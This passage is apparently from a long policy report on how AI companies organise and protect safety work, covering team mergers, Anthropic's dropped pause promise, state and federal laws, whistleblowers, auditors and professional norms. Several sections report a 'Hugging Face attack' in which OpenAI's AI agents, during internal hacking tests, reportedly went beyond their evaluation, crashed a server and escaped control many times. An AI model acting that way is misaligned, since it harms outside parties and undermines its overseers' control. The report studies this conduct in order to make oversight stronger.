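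The Hugging Face attack may have influenced what OpenAI did with Preparedness at the end of July, and some people have connected the change with the attack because of the timing. But Stan's article about the merger of safety and research appeared on 11 July, before anyone had publicly linked OpenAI's agents to the attack, so the broader reorganisation began for other reasons.

Some of the work continued. On the day of its denial, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which discusses preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said that this evidence and the Hugging Face attack had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards throughout training. The company was therefore still using the framework, although the staff who gathered the evidence may have started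 that work while the old team existed.

The three dismissed researchers addressed their October letter partly to the Safety Advisory Group, which suggests that the group also still existed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. The company says it contains models during the research stage, tests and monitors them when its own staff use them, and guards against misuse after release.

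It is less clear who is responsible for the overall judgement. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* points out that OpenAI had not said who now signs off on assessments of what its models can do. OpenAI most likely kept the framework and most of the duties but broke up the separate team, which had its own head. Organisation charts from before and after July would settle much of the dispute, but OpenAI has not released them.

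### Other companies' teams

Microsoft and Meta broke up responsible AI teams before most of OpenAI's changes. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven, and the company closed it in March 2023 during a round of 10,000 layoffs. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company, but the staff it lost had worked with designers to apply such rules to products.

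Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members into the group that built its generative AI products. It said they would keep supporting responsible AI across the company. Both teams dealt with a wide range of harms, such as bias, and did not focus on catastrophic dangers.

Google DeepMind has a steadier record. DeepMind's research on the safety of very advanced AI continued after Google merged it with another research group, Google Brain, in April 2023. In August 2024, while OpenAI was losing safety researchers, Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has updated it since.

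But a safety team can keep growing while the company publishes its findings late. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, but people who relied on the report still had to decide whether to trust the model without it.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 with AI safety as its stated purpose. It adopted a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has a senior executive responsible for carrying it out. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued similar research there, so some of Superalignment's work continued, but he could no longer test OpenAI's unreleased models or object to their launch.

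The companies appear to differ partly because outsiders know more about some of them than others. Reporters have followed OpenAI closely, and many of its former employees have spoken to them. Executives at Anthropic or Google DeepMind could cut a safety team's computing power for three months without anyone reporting it. The evidence indicates that some safety teams have lasted, but not that their managers have always given them what they needed.

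### Integration and independence

When a company merges its safety team with its research or product teams, it usually says that safety will become part of everyone's work. This can be true, because an evaluator who works with the developers can test early versions and ask for changes while they are still easy to make. A separate team that receives a finished model has only a few weeks to test it, after the company has announced a launch and spent most of the money. The Hugging Face attack strengthens this argument because it happened during testing inside OpenAI, so a team that only checked models just before release would have been too late.

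The case for independence is that a manager who also has to deliver a more capable model by the end of the quarter has a reason to prefer the mildest reading of an evaluator's results. He can put pressure on her without ordering her to change anything, by asking for one more test, describing the danger as theoretical, or giving the next assignment to somebody easier to work with.

Dividing the work by subject creates another difficulty because some dangers span more than one subject. Suppose a model can give a beginner moderately useful advice on making a pathogen and can also break into a laboratory supplier's ordering system. The biology and cybersecurity leaders may each judge their part of the risk acceptable, but someone has to notice that a user could combine the two. Constantin made a similar point about Preparedness, writing that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain could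 do this if she has the time and staff, and OpenAI's reply suggests that it is her responsibility.

A company may publish more safety papers, hire more people with "safety" in their titles and mention safety more often whether or not anyone can still resist a launch, so this evidence fits both accounts of a merger. The following observations would better distinguish between the two.

| What to look for | If safety work has spread | If the independent voice has gone |
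|---|---|---|
| Timing of tests | Evaluators test early versions and developers change them | Evaluators still get the model late, with less time to test it |
| Response to bad results | Launches change or slip at least as often as before | Delays become rare, though models grow more dangerous |
| Disagreements | Safety staff can take an objection to the board | The research lead settles every objection |
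| Combined risks | A named person assesses the whole model | Each leader approves one subject |
| Resources | Safety tests get as much computing power as before, or more | Managers move the computing power to other work |

Fewer delayed launches could mean that the merger helped, because developers fixed more problems before the final test, or that it did harm, because final reports described unfixed flaws more gently. An outside auditor could find out which by taking a sample of models that launched on time and checking whether developers had fixed the serious flaws found in early tests.

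The public evidence about OpenAI is mixed on this test. The company used its framework to assess Astra and says it has strengthened safeguards during training, which is what integration should achieve. But Jain works under a vice president of both research and safety, so the same executive is responsible for producing stronger models and for judging their dangers. It isn't public whether Jain or the subject leaders can take an objection past that executive to the board.

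The old arrangement did not guarantee good judgement either. Brockman acknowledged in August that OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking skills, The Next Web reports. The company must have made at least part of that mistake while Preparedness was still a central team, because the attack on Hugging Face took place in July. A dedicated team can miss a danger if its tests are poor, or find one and fail to persuade anyone. The merger has probably made OpenAI's safety staff less independent, but it is much less certain that it has weakened their tests.

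### How Anthropic rewrote its pause rule

Even a team that keeps its people and its place in the company can lose influence if the company changes its safety framework. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous they were and set safeguards for each level. The company promised to pause training or release if it could not provide the safeguards a model's capabilities required.

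Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it puts some of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic may still delay a model that it thinks could cause a catastrophe, but it no longer commits to doing so if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

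Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop alone while competitors rushed ahead. The company also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had not passed the rules it had hoped for, and that one company probably couldn't provide some of the required safeguards. Protecting a model from the best-resourced foreign spies, for example, might need a government's help.

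The first reason is partly persuasive. If Anthropic stopped for six months and its customers moved to a company with weaker safeguards, the pause might not reduce anyone's risk. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters only when the company would lose something by keeping it. The argument depends on how other developers and governments would respond if a leading company stopped. Other developers might take its customers, or they might treat the pause as proof of danger and slow down as well. No leading company has tested this with a long pause, so Anthropic's prediction is plausible but unproven.

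The rewrite also committed Anthropic to publishing a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. The new version gives outsiders more information but less assurance that the company will stop. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the openness but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

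OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Such a clause means that a developer with weaker safeguards can influence those of a more careful company.

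Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and can appoint some of its directors. Anthropic published the new version, and California now requires large developers to publish such changes, but nobody outside the company had to approve the new version.

The rewrite changes what an evaluator at Anthropic has to prove. If she had found a catastrophic danger in January 2026 and the safeguards weren't ready, she could have pointed to the company's promise to pause. By March, the same results would not have been enough, because executives would also have asked how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic was, which her tests don't measure.

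## Outside rules that hold a company to its safety function

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had to agree. Economists call this a commitment problem. A company may be sincere when it makes a promise, but if it can cancel the promise alone, others can rely on the promise only while it is easy to keep. For a safety function to outlast a change of managers or a bad quarter, someone outside the company has to be able to object and act on the objection.

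Suppose a company has promised to delay any model that fails a safety test. One fails, and delaying it by two months would cost $300 million in profit. Breaking the promise would cost $100 million, because some customers and staff would leave. The company is therefore $200 million better off launching on time, and a fine will deter it only if it expects to pay more than that. If the regulator has a one-in-two chance of catching the company, the fine has to exceed $400 million. A court order against the launch depends less on the size of the fine, because executives who defy a judge also risk jail.

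Outside rules can protect a safety team, a document such as a safety framework, or an outcome such as keeping a dangerous model off the market. The main rules for AI companies differ in which of these they protect, but none primarily protects a team.

| Device | Who can enforce it | What it mainly protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 conditions | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | A board committee and its veto | Whether the committee hears of problems in time |
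| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, by choosing directors | A say over who runs the company | A large majority of shareholders can change the trust |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | A document | The company writes the document and can weaken it |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The European Commission | An outcome and, in part, a team | The Commission may choose not to act |
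| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Federal officials and state attorneys general | A document and, in emergencies, an outcome | Officials who answer to the president make the main decisions |
| White House Accord | Nobody | A promise | Everything |

### A board committee with a veto

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. OpenAI restructured that company in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object if the company met certain conditions. Several of these conditions concern the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee.

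The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI allows the company's safety committee to halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. When the company's directors decide safety questions, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and receives its papers.

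The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. The *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned over the restructuring, quotes this testimony and adds that Kolter reported no resistance. A critic had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed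 its values on the company. The two formal requests for delay are some evidence against that, though OpenAI hasn't said which models they affected or why the committee made them.

It is less clear that the committee can find problems for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an advocacy scorecard on the restructuring. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

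The Hugging Face attack shows why the committee needs information as much as a veto. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's evaluations, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it could have demanded a say in those decisions, but only if somebody told it about them. It isn't public whether anyone did.

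### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than advanced AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

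Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court order would matter far more than the penalties. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman responds that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI developer has identified. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

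If Bonta wins, a company's public statements about safety will be easier to enforce, even when no AI law required them. This would partly solve the commitment problem, but it would also give company lawyers a reason to make future statements vaguer.

The suit also exposes a weakness in the 2025 conditions. They entitle the attorney general to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and to timely information, but they don't let his staff inspect the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

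### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's directors. If the directors neglected safety, the trustees could choose different ones. This power is strong but slow, so it does little for an evaluator who needs 1,000 chips within days.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment when it described the design in 2023. The design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement, a power that investors who wanted faster launches could in principle use. OpenAI's conditions are harder to undo because an elected official is a party to them. But Anthropic's trustees, unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, don't also sit on the board they are meant to check.

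### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could drop its pause rule without breaking the law.

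A company can also write a weaker document for the state to enforce. The coalition Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI did this in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code of practice. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework, in which it promises to stop developing a model further if the model reaches a critical level of danger, and to work with outside testers. In the new document, OpenAI doesn't promise to stop and says only that it "may" seek outside input. If the coalition is right, OpenAI can break the stricter promises without facing SB 53's penalties, although Bonta's suit may show that other laws apply.

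SB 53 also defines the incidents that companies must report narrowly. As enacted, it counts a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, which SB 53 lacks. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its framework, but if the framework is weak, an audit will only show whether the company followed weak rules.

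The EU AI Act protects an outcome more directly by requiring developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks from those models, whatever they promise in their own frameworks. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can restrict a model that remains dangerous. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, but those that don't sign it must prove their compliance another way.

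The code also gives a safety team some protection. Companies that sign it promise to give the people who manage these risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. It recommends that the work be monitored by a senior executive who is not also in charge of research or products. OpenAI's head of safety reports to a vice president of both research and safety, which seems to conflict with that advice unless another executive does the monitoring.

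### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would close some of these gaps at the federal level. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company couldn't satisfy the law with an empty one. Developers would also have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if it hurt no one.

Each year an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework. The auditor would also assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework, which is the closest the bill comes to protecting a safety team. If those managers had lost their staff or their access to the chief executive, the auditor would have to report it, but the company wouldn't have to restore either.

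The bill's June draft relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over a model's release, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger.

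Only some of the maximum penalties would exceed the $200 million that the company gains by breaking its promise. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly matter to it. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum of $1 million a day would total $60 million for a single violation lasting two months, still less than the gain. Defying an emergency order for two months would cost up to $600 million, at $10 million a day. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $900 million.

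The law would still depend on officials who want to use it. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, who appoints the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers, but not lower them. State attorneys general could also sue a company, which would help if federal officials did nothing. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the states would have to wait until that case ended, so a federal government friendly to the company could delay them by filing a weak case and letting it drag on.

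Executives can also try to influence the people who write such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI has publicly backed annual independent audits. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political group opposed to rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI says the donation was personal.

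The bill is still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan wants to add audits of companies that use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement, and that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to her changes.

### The data protection officer as a model

None of these laws stops a company from dismissing the head of its safety team for an unwelcome finding. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does protect data protection officers from this kind of dismissal. Public bodies and many companies must appoint such an officer to advise them on data protection law and check whether they follow it. Article 38(3) bars the employer from telling the officer how to do this work and from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management.

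In 2018 a German company, Leistritz, dismissed its data protection officer, who also ran its legal department, because it was outsourcing both kinds of work. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the GDPR itself forbids only dismissals connected with the officer's tasks. But it let Germany keep a stricter rule, under which an employer needs a serious reason to dismiss an officer at all, as long as companies can still remove one who is unqualified or neglects the job.

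When AI companies close a safety team, they usually say it is part of a reorganisation. A rule like Article 38(3) would not stop a genuine reorganisation, and an evaluator who suspected it was a pretext for dismissing her would have to prove it. Germany's rule would protect her better because her employer would have to justify the dismissal.

A second German case dealt with conflicts of interest. X-FAB Dresden had removed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, which represents employees. The court ruled in 2023 that an officer may not hold another position that involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. By the same reasoning, an AI safety officer should not also decide which models the company trains and when it sells them.

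European data protection authorities asked organisations and data protection officers how the system works in practice, and received more than 17,000 replies in 2023. Most officers said that they had the skills they needed and that nobody told them how to do their work. But the authorities also found that some officers lacked enough time or resources, some had conflicting duties, and some did not report to top management. The replies may be too favourable, since officers with no influence had little reason to say so on a form their employer might read.

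### What an AI safety officer would need

Suppose a law required every large AI developer to appoint a safety officer, and the evaluator got the job. Protection from dismissal would help her only if the company couldn't get rid of her in other ways. It could let her contract run out, so she would need a fixed term of perhaps five years. It could also abolish her post, so the law should require the company to keep the post filled.

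The board's safety committee, not the chief executive, should decide whether to remove the company's head of safety. EU banking law has a similar rule: a bank can't remove its head of risk without the approval of the directors who supervise management. An AI law could also require the company to send the regulator its reasons 30 days before the head of safety leaves, so the regulator has time to ask whether she had recently objected to a launch.

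An AI safety officer would need resources that the company couldn't quietly reduce. A data protection officer can do much of the job with documents and interviews, but an AI safety officer needs evaluators, early access to models and a lot of computing power. A law could require the company to agree on a yearly amount of computing power with her and report to the regulator how much her staff received. If she needed 1,000 chips for two weeks and got 500, the report would show the shortfall.

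Legislators would also have to decide whether the safety officer could stop a launch. A veto would let one unelected employee decide how much risk the public should bear, and the company would try hard to appoint someone who never used it. A better rule might let her delay a launch for two weeks while she took her objection to the board and the regulator. A mistaken objection would lose the company some money, but the regulator would have time to act on a valid one.

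Such a law would protect the officer but not her team. Managers could leave her in her post and move her best evaluators to product work, so the law should also protect the people who run her tests from retaliation.

### Whistleblowers

Some employees will need to warn someone outside the company. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously, and must tell them each month what has happened to their report.

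This part of SB 53 would not protect an evaluator who sent her findings to a journalist or a nonprofit testing group. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, one of whom said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, shows that the limit could matter. Companies have a legitimate reason to protect their model designs, and a law could accommodate this by letting staff speak to approved auditors who are bound to secrecy.

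Federal protection for AI whistleblowers is uncertain. The June draft of the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* had a section forbidding retaliation against them, but Trahan's summary of the July FRONTIER Act lists no such section.

Even a good statute may not protect many people. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report fraud at American public companies. The law professor Richard Moberly found that in the act's first three years, only 3.6% of employees who complained of retaliation won at the first stage. Some of the complaints were probably weak, but the figure would still discourage an evaluator deciding whether to risk her career. SB 53 is meant to improve the odds. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

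### Who pays the auditor

An outside auditor can check a company's claims without risking a job there, but may still want the company's business next year. The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer from tying an auditor's pay to the results of the audit. The developer would still choose the auditor, and could choose a more lenient one for the next audit.

For the largest developers, the bill would add an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private firm that would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The firm would send its reports to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes first. It would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would give the firm a reason to report problems, but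 the company would still hire it and pay its fees.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to end this dependence with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies would join voluntarily, so those with the most to hide could stay out.

Good experimental evidence supports changing who hires and pays auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a trial of 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the regulator assigned the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely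 to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less.

The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Repeating the measurements may have been essential, and that is harder for AI than for smoke, because competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, while competent inspectors will roughly agree on how much dust is in a chimney.

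The White House Accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, also relies on auditors. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to make sure their tools don't break into other systems, Reuters reports. The agreement is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can look for another or stop taking part. A regulator might still argue, as Bonta has about OpenAI's earlier statements, that a company misleads the public when it breaks such a promise.

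### Whether required safety work becomes box-ticking

Sceptics object that a company forced to have a safety officer, a framework and an audit will comply without becoming any safer. Research on other kinds of corporate compliance partly supports them. The sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002 to see which diversity policies were followed by more women and black people in management. Training managers about bias, which is easy to provide and document, did little. The broadest gains came after workplaces made a particular person or committee responsible for the results.

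The companies that adopted each policy were not a random sample, and those that appointed someone may have cared more to begin with. But the study suggests that some required functions achieve more than others, and that a named officer is a better choice than another mandatory course. The study also had an outcome that anyone could count, whereas AI safety has no equally simple measure, so an officer could hold her post for years before outsiders could tell whether she had made a difference.

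Frequent inspections also seem to help hold companies to their commitments. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. The plants were more likely to keep that promise if regulators often inspected them and their competitors. Plants with a poor record were less likely to keep it, as were those that had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. That finding about threats counts against relying on heavy fines alone. SB 53 does not create inspectors who routinely visit AI companies.

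A visiting inspector could ask the safety officer for her last five objections and find out what the company did about each. If the officer has approved forty models without objecting to any, the developers may be careful, but the inspector would have good reason to retest one of the models.

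## Professional norms among people who do AI safety work

A law can require a company to employ a safety officer, and an inspector can read her files, but if she softens a finding early enough, the inspector may see nothing wrong. Professions deal with this by giving their members obligations that come from outside the workplace. A structural engineer whose employer tells her to approve an unsafe bridge can answer that she would lose her licence. The employer can't exempt her from her profession's rules, and if it dismisses her, it will struggle to find a more obliging replacement because other licensed engineers must follow the same rules.

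Several things make the engineer's refusal likely. She learned in training what a sound bridge is, before she had an employer. Written standards let her show that she isn't just being difficult. Engineers at other firms, who may one day decide whether to hire her, would think less of her if she gave in. And the profession can exclude her, which would hurt her far more than losing one job.

### How professions spread and win control of work

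In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three processes that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Governments and powerful partners impose requirements (coercive), organisations that are unsure what to do copy others (mimetic), and members of a profession share training and contacts, so they make similar decisions wherever they work (normative).

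The spread of professional norms can help a safety function outlive a particular team. If a company closes its team, evaluators elsewhere still know how to run the tests and expect a serious developer to run them. But DiMaggio and Powell did not think organisations necessarily work better as they become more alike. If every evaluator has learned the same flawed test, nobody is likely to notice the flaw.

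The sociologist Andrew Abbott studied how an occupation wins control, or "jurisdiction", over a task. *The System of Professions* (1988) divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. An AI evaluator diagnoses what a model can do, infers from incomplete evidence how dangerous that is, and recommends a treatment such as a safeguard or a delay. Evaluators have to defend their claim to this work in the workplace, before the public and in law, against other occupations that want it.

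An evaluator's rivals include security engineers, lawyers and the developers who built the model. If her tests become so routine that a product engineer can run them with a script, the company may decide it doesn't need her. But executives have no particular reason to defer to her if her reasoning is so personal that nobody can follow it. Most evaluators now have what Abbott called advisory jurisdiction, a recognised right to comment on work that another group controls.

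### Internal auditors and the line to the board

Internal auditors have a similar job to an internal safety team, because their employer pays them to find fault with its work. They check, for example, whether its accounts are accurate and whether staff follow its rules. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, dates from 1941 and publishes standards for the job. Under the version in force since January 2025, the chief auditor reports directly to the board, which must authorise her appointment and removal. Auditors should not assess activities they were responsible for within the past year. An outside assessor must review the whole audit department at least every five years.

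The standards also require the chief auditor to speak up if she believes managers have accepted more risk than the company can tolerate. She has to raise it with them and, if that fails, with the board, though she doesn't have to persuade them.

Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the American telephone company WorldCom, used this route in June 2002. Her staff had found that the company was recording running costs as investments, which made it look far more profitable than it was. The chief financial officer, who was her administrative boss, asked her to postpone the audit. She took it to the head of the board's audit committee instead. Within weeks the company had dismissed the chief financial officer and disclosed an error of $3.8 billion. Besides her access to the board, Cooper had accounting rules that settled whether she was right. An AI evaluator with the same access might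 still have to argue about whether her test measured anything important.

The Institute can withdraw the certificate of an auditor who breaks its code, but this is a mild threat because people in most countries can do the job without one. Auditors get more support from outsiders who expect companies to have them. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function.

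These protections often fail. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed about 500 chief auditors in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). More than half said that someone had told them at least once to leave out or change an important finding. The survey shows that managers still try this after decades of professional standards, but not that the auditors obeyed.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

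The American nuclear industry built a system with stronger sanctions after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Later that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect the plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews to explain how INPO changed the industry.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch the operators at work and know where problems tend to be. INPO then gives the plant a grade, which it doesn't publish. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's yearly conference in which the chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. An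 executive who might dismiss a government inspector as not understanding his plant can't easily say the same of people who run the same kind of plant better.

The executives cared about each other's plants because a serious accident at one could turn the public against all of them, which is what Rees's title refers to. They also had money at stake, because under American law the owners of every reactor must help pay for a major accident at any one of them. The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

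Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the managers of Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its recovery plans were unlikely to work, and the company's president and chairman soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator behind it.

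Emergency shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Critics thought the regulator relied too much on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official's complaint that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a hole in the reactor's lid that inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had missed. Acid had eaten through the thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

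AI companies would find INPO hard to copy. Most electricity companies in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing a visitor their weaknesses. If evaluators from Google spent two weeks inside OpenAI, they would learn things that could help Google take OpenAI's customers.

### How AI safety work compares

AI safety work has some of the ingredients of a profession but hardly any of the sanctions.

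| | Internal audit | Nuclear plants | AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Optional examination | Government licence for reactor operators, after accredited training | No common requirement |
| Code | The Institute's standards | INPO's standards, on top of the law | General computing codes and company policies |
| Outside check | Review every five years | INPO visit about every two years | Only where a company agrees or a law requires it |
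| Where an objection goes | The board | INPO or the regulator | Depends on the company |
| Main sanction | Loss of certificate or of the board's trust | Low ranking, costlier insurance, the regulator | Loss of reputation |

Newcomers often enter the field through programmes such as MATS, where they spend several months doing research with an experienced mentor. The mentors teach good working habits and recommend the best participants to employers. This resembles professional training, but evaluators do not have to complete such a programme, and no professional body can bar them from practising.

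The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society for computer scientists, has a code of ethics in which it tells members to report signs of risks that might cause harm, and says that they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders don't act. It can expel a member who breaks the code, but AI companies don't require membership, so an expelled evaluator could keep their job.

Shared methods are also at an early stage. Many evaluators use the same software, but they have no agreed rule for when a result should stop a launch. They don't all see themselves as part of one field, either. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of experts' views, describes AI safety and AI ethics as two divided camps. It found that researchers who collect data from people and those who run technical tests struggle to make their results comparable. If a psychologist found that a chatbot made lonely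 users more dependent on it, while an engineer found that it passed every automated test, they would have no common standard for deciding what the company should do.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Its members exchange safety information, but unlike INPO, the US nuclear power industry's association, the Forum doesn't send inspectors to rank its members.

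A licence would give evaluators a stronger sanction, but it might come too early. Examiners would have to decide what every evaluator should know, while tests for AI agents have changed a great deal in two years. A licence could also exclude self-taught researchers, who have done some of the best work. A duty like the internal auditor's, to record serious objections and take them to the board, would be useful even while evaluators disagree about methods.

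### What staff have told researchers

Most research on people who do AI safety work concerns "responsible AI", which covers fairness and privacy as well as safety. Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for a study published in 2021. Many had taken on the work in addition to their official jobs. Their companies mostly reacted to bad publicity, and rarely counted efforts to prevent harm when judging an employee's performance.

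Sanna Ali and colleagues reported similar problems in 2023, after interviewing 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. The interviewees struggled to get attention when everyone else was preparing for a launch, and they had trouble turning ethical concerns into the numbers managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they needed for their work. Those who objected took considerable personal risk because they had no established procedure for doing so.

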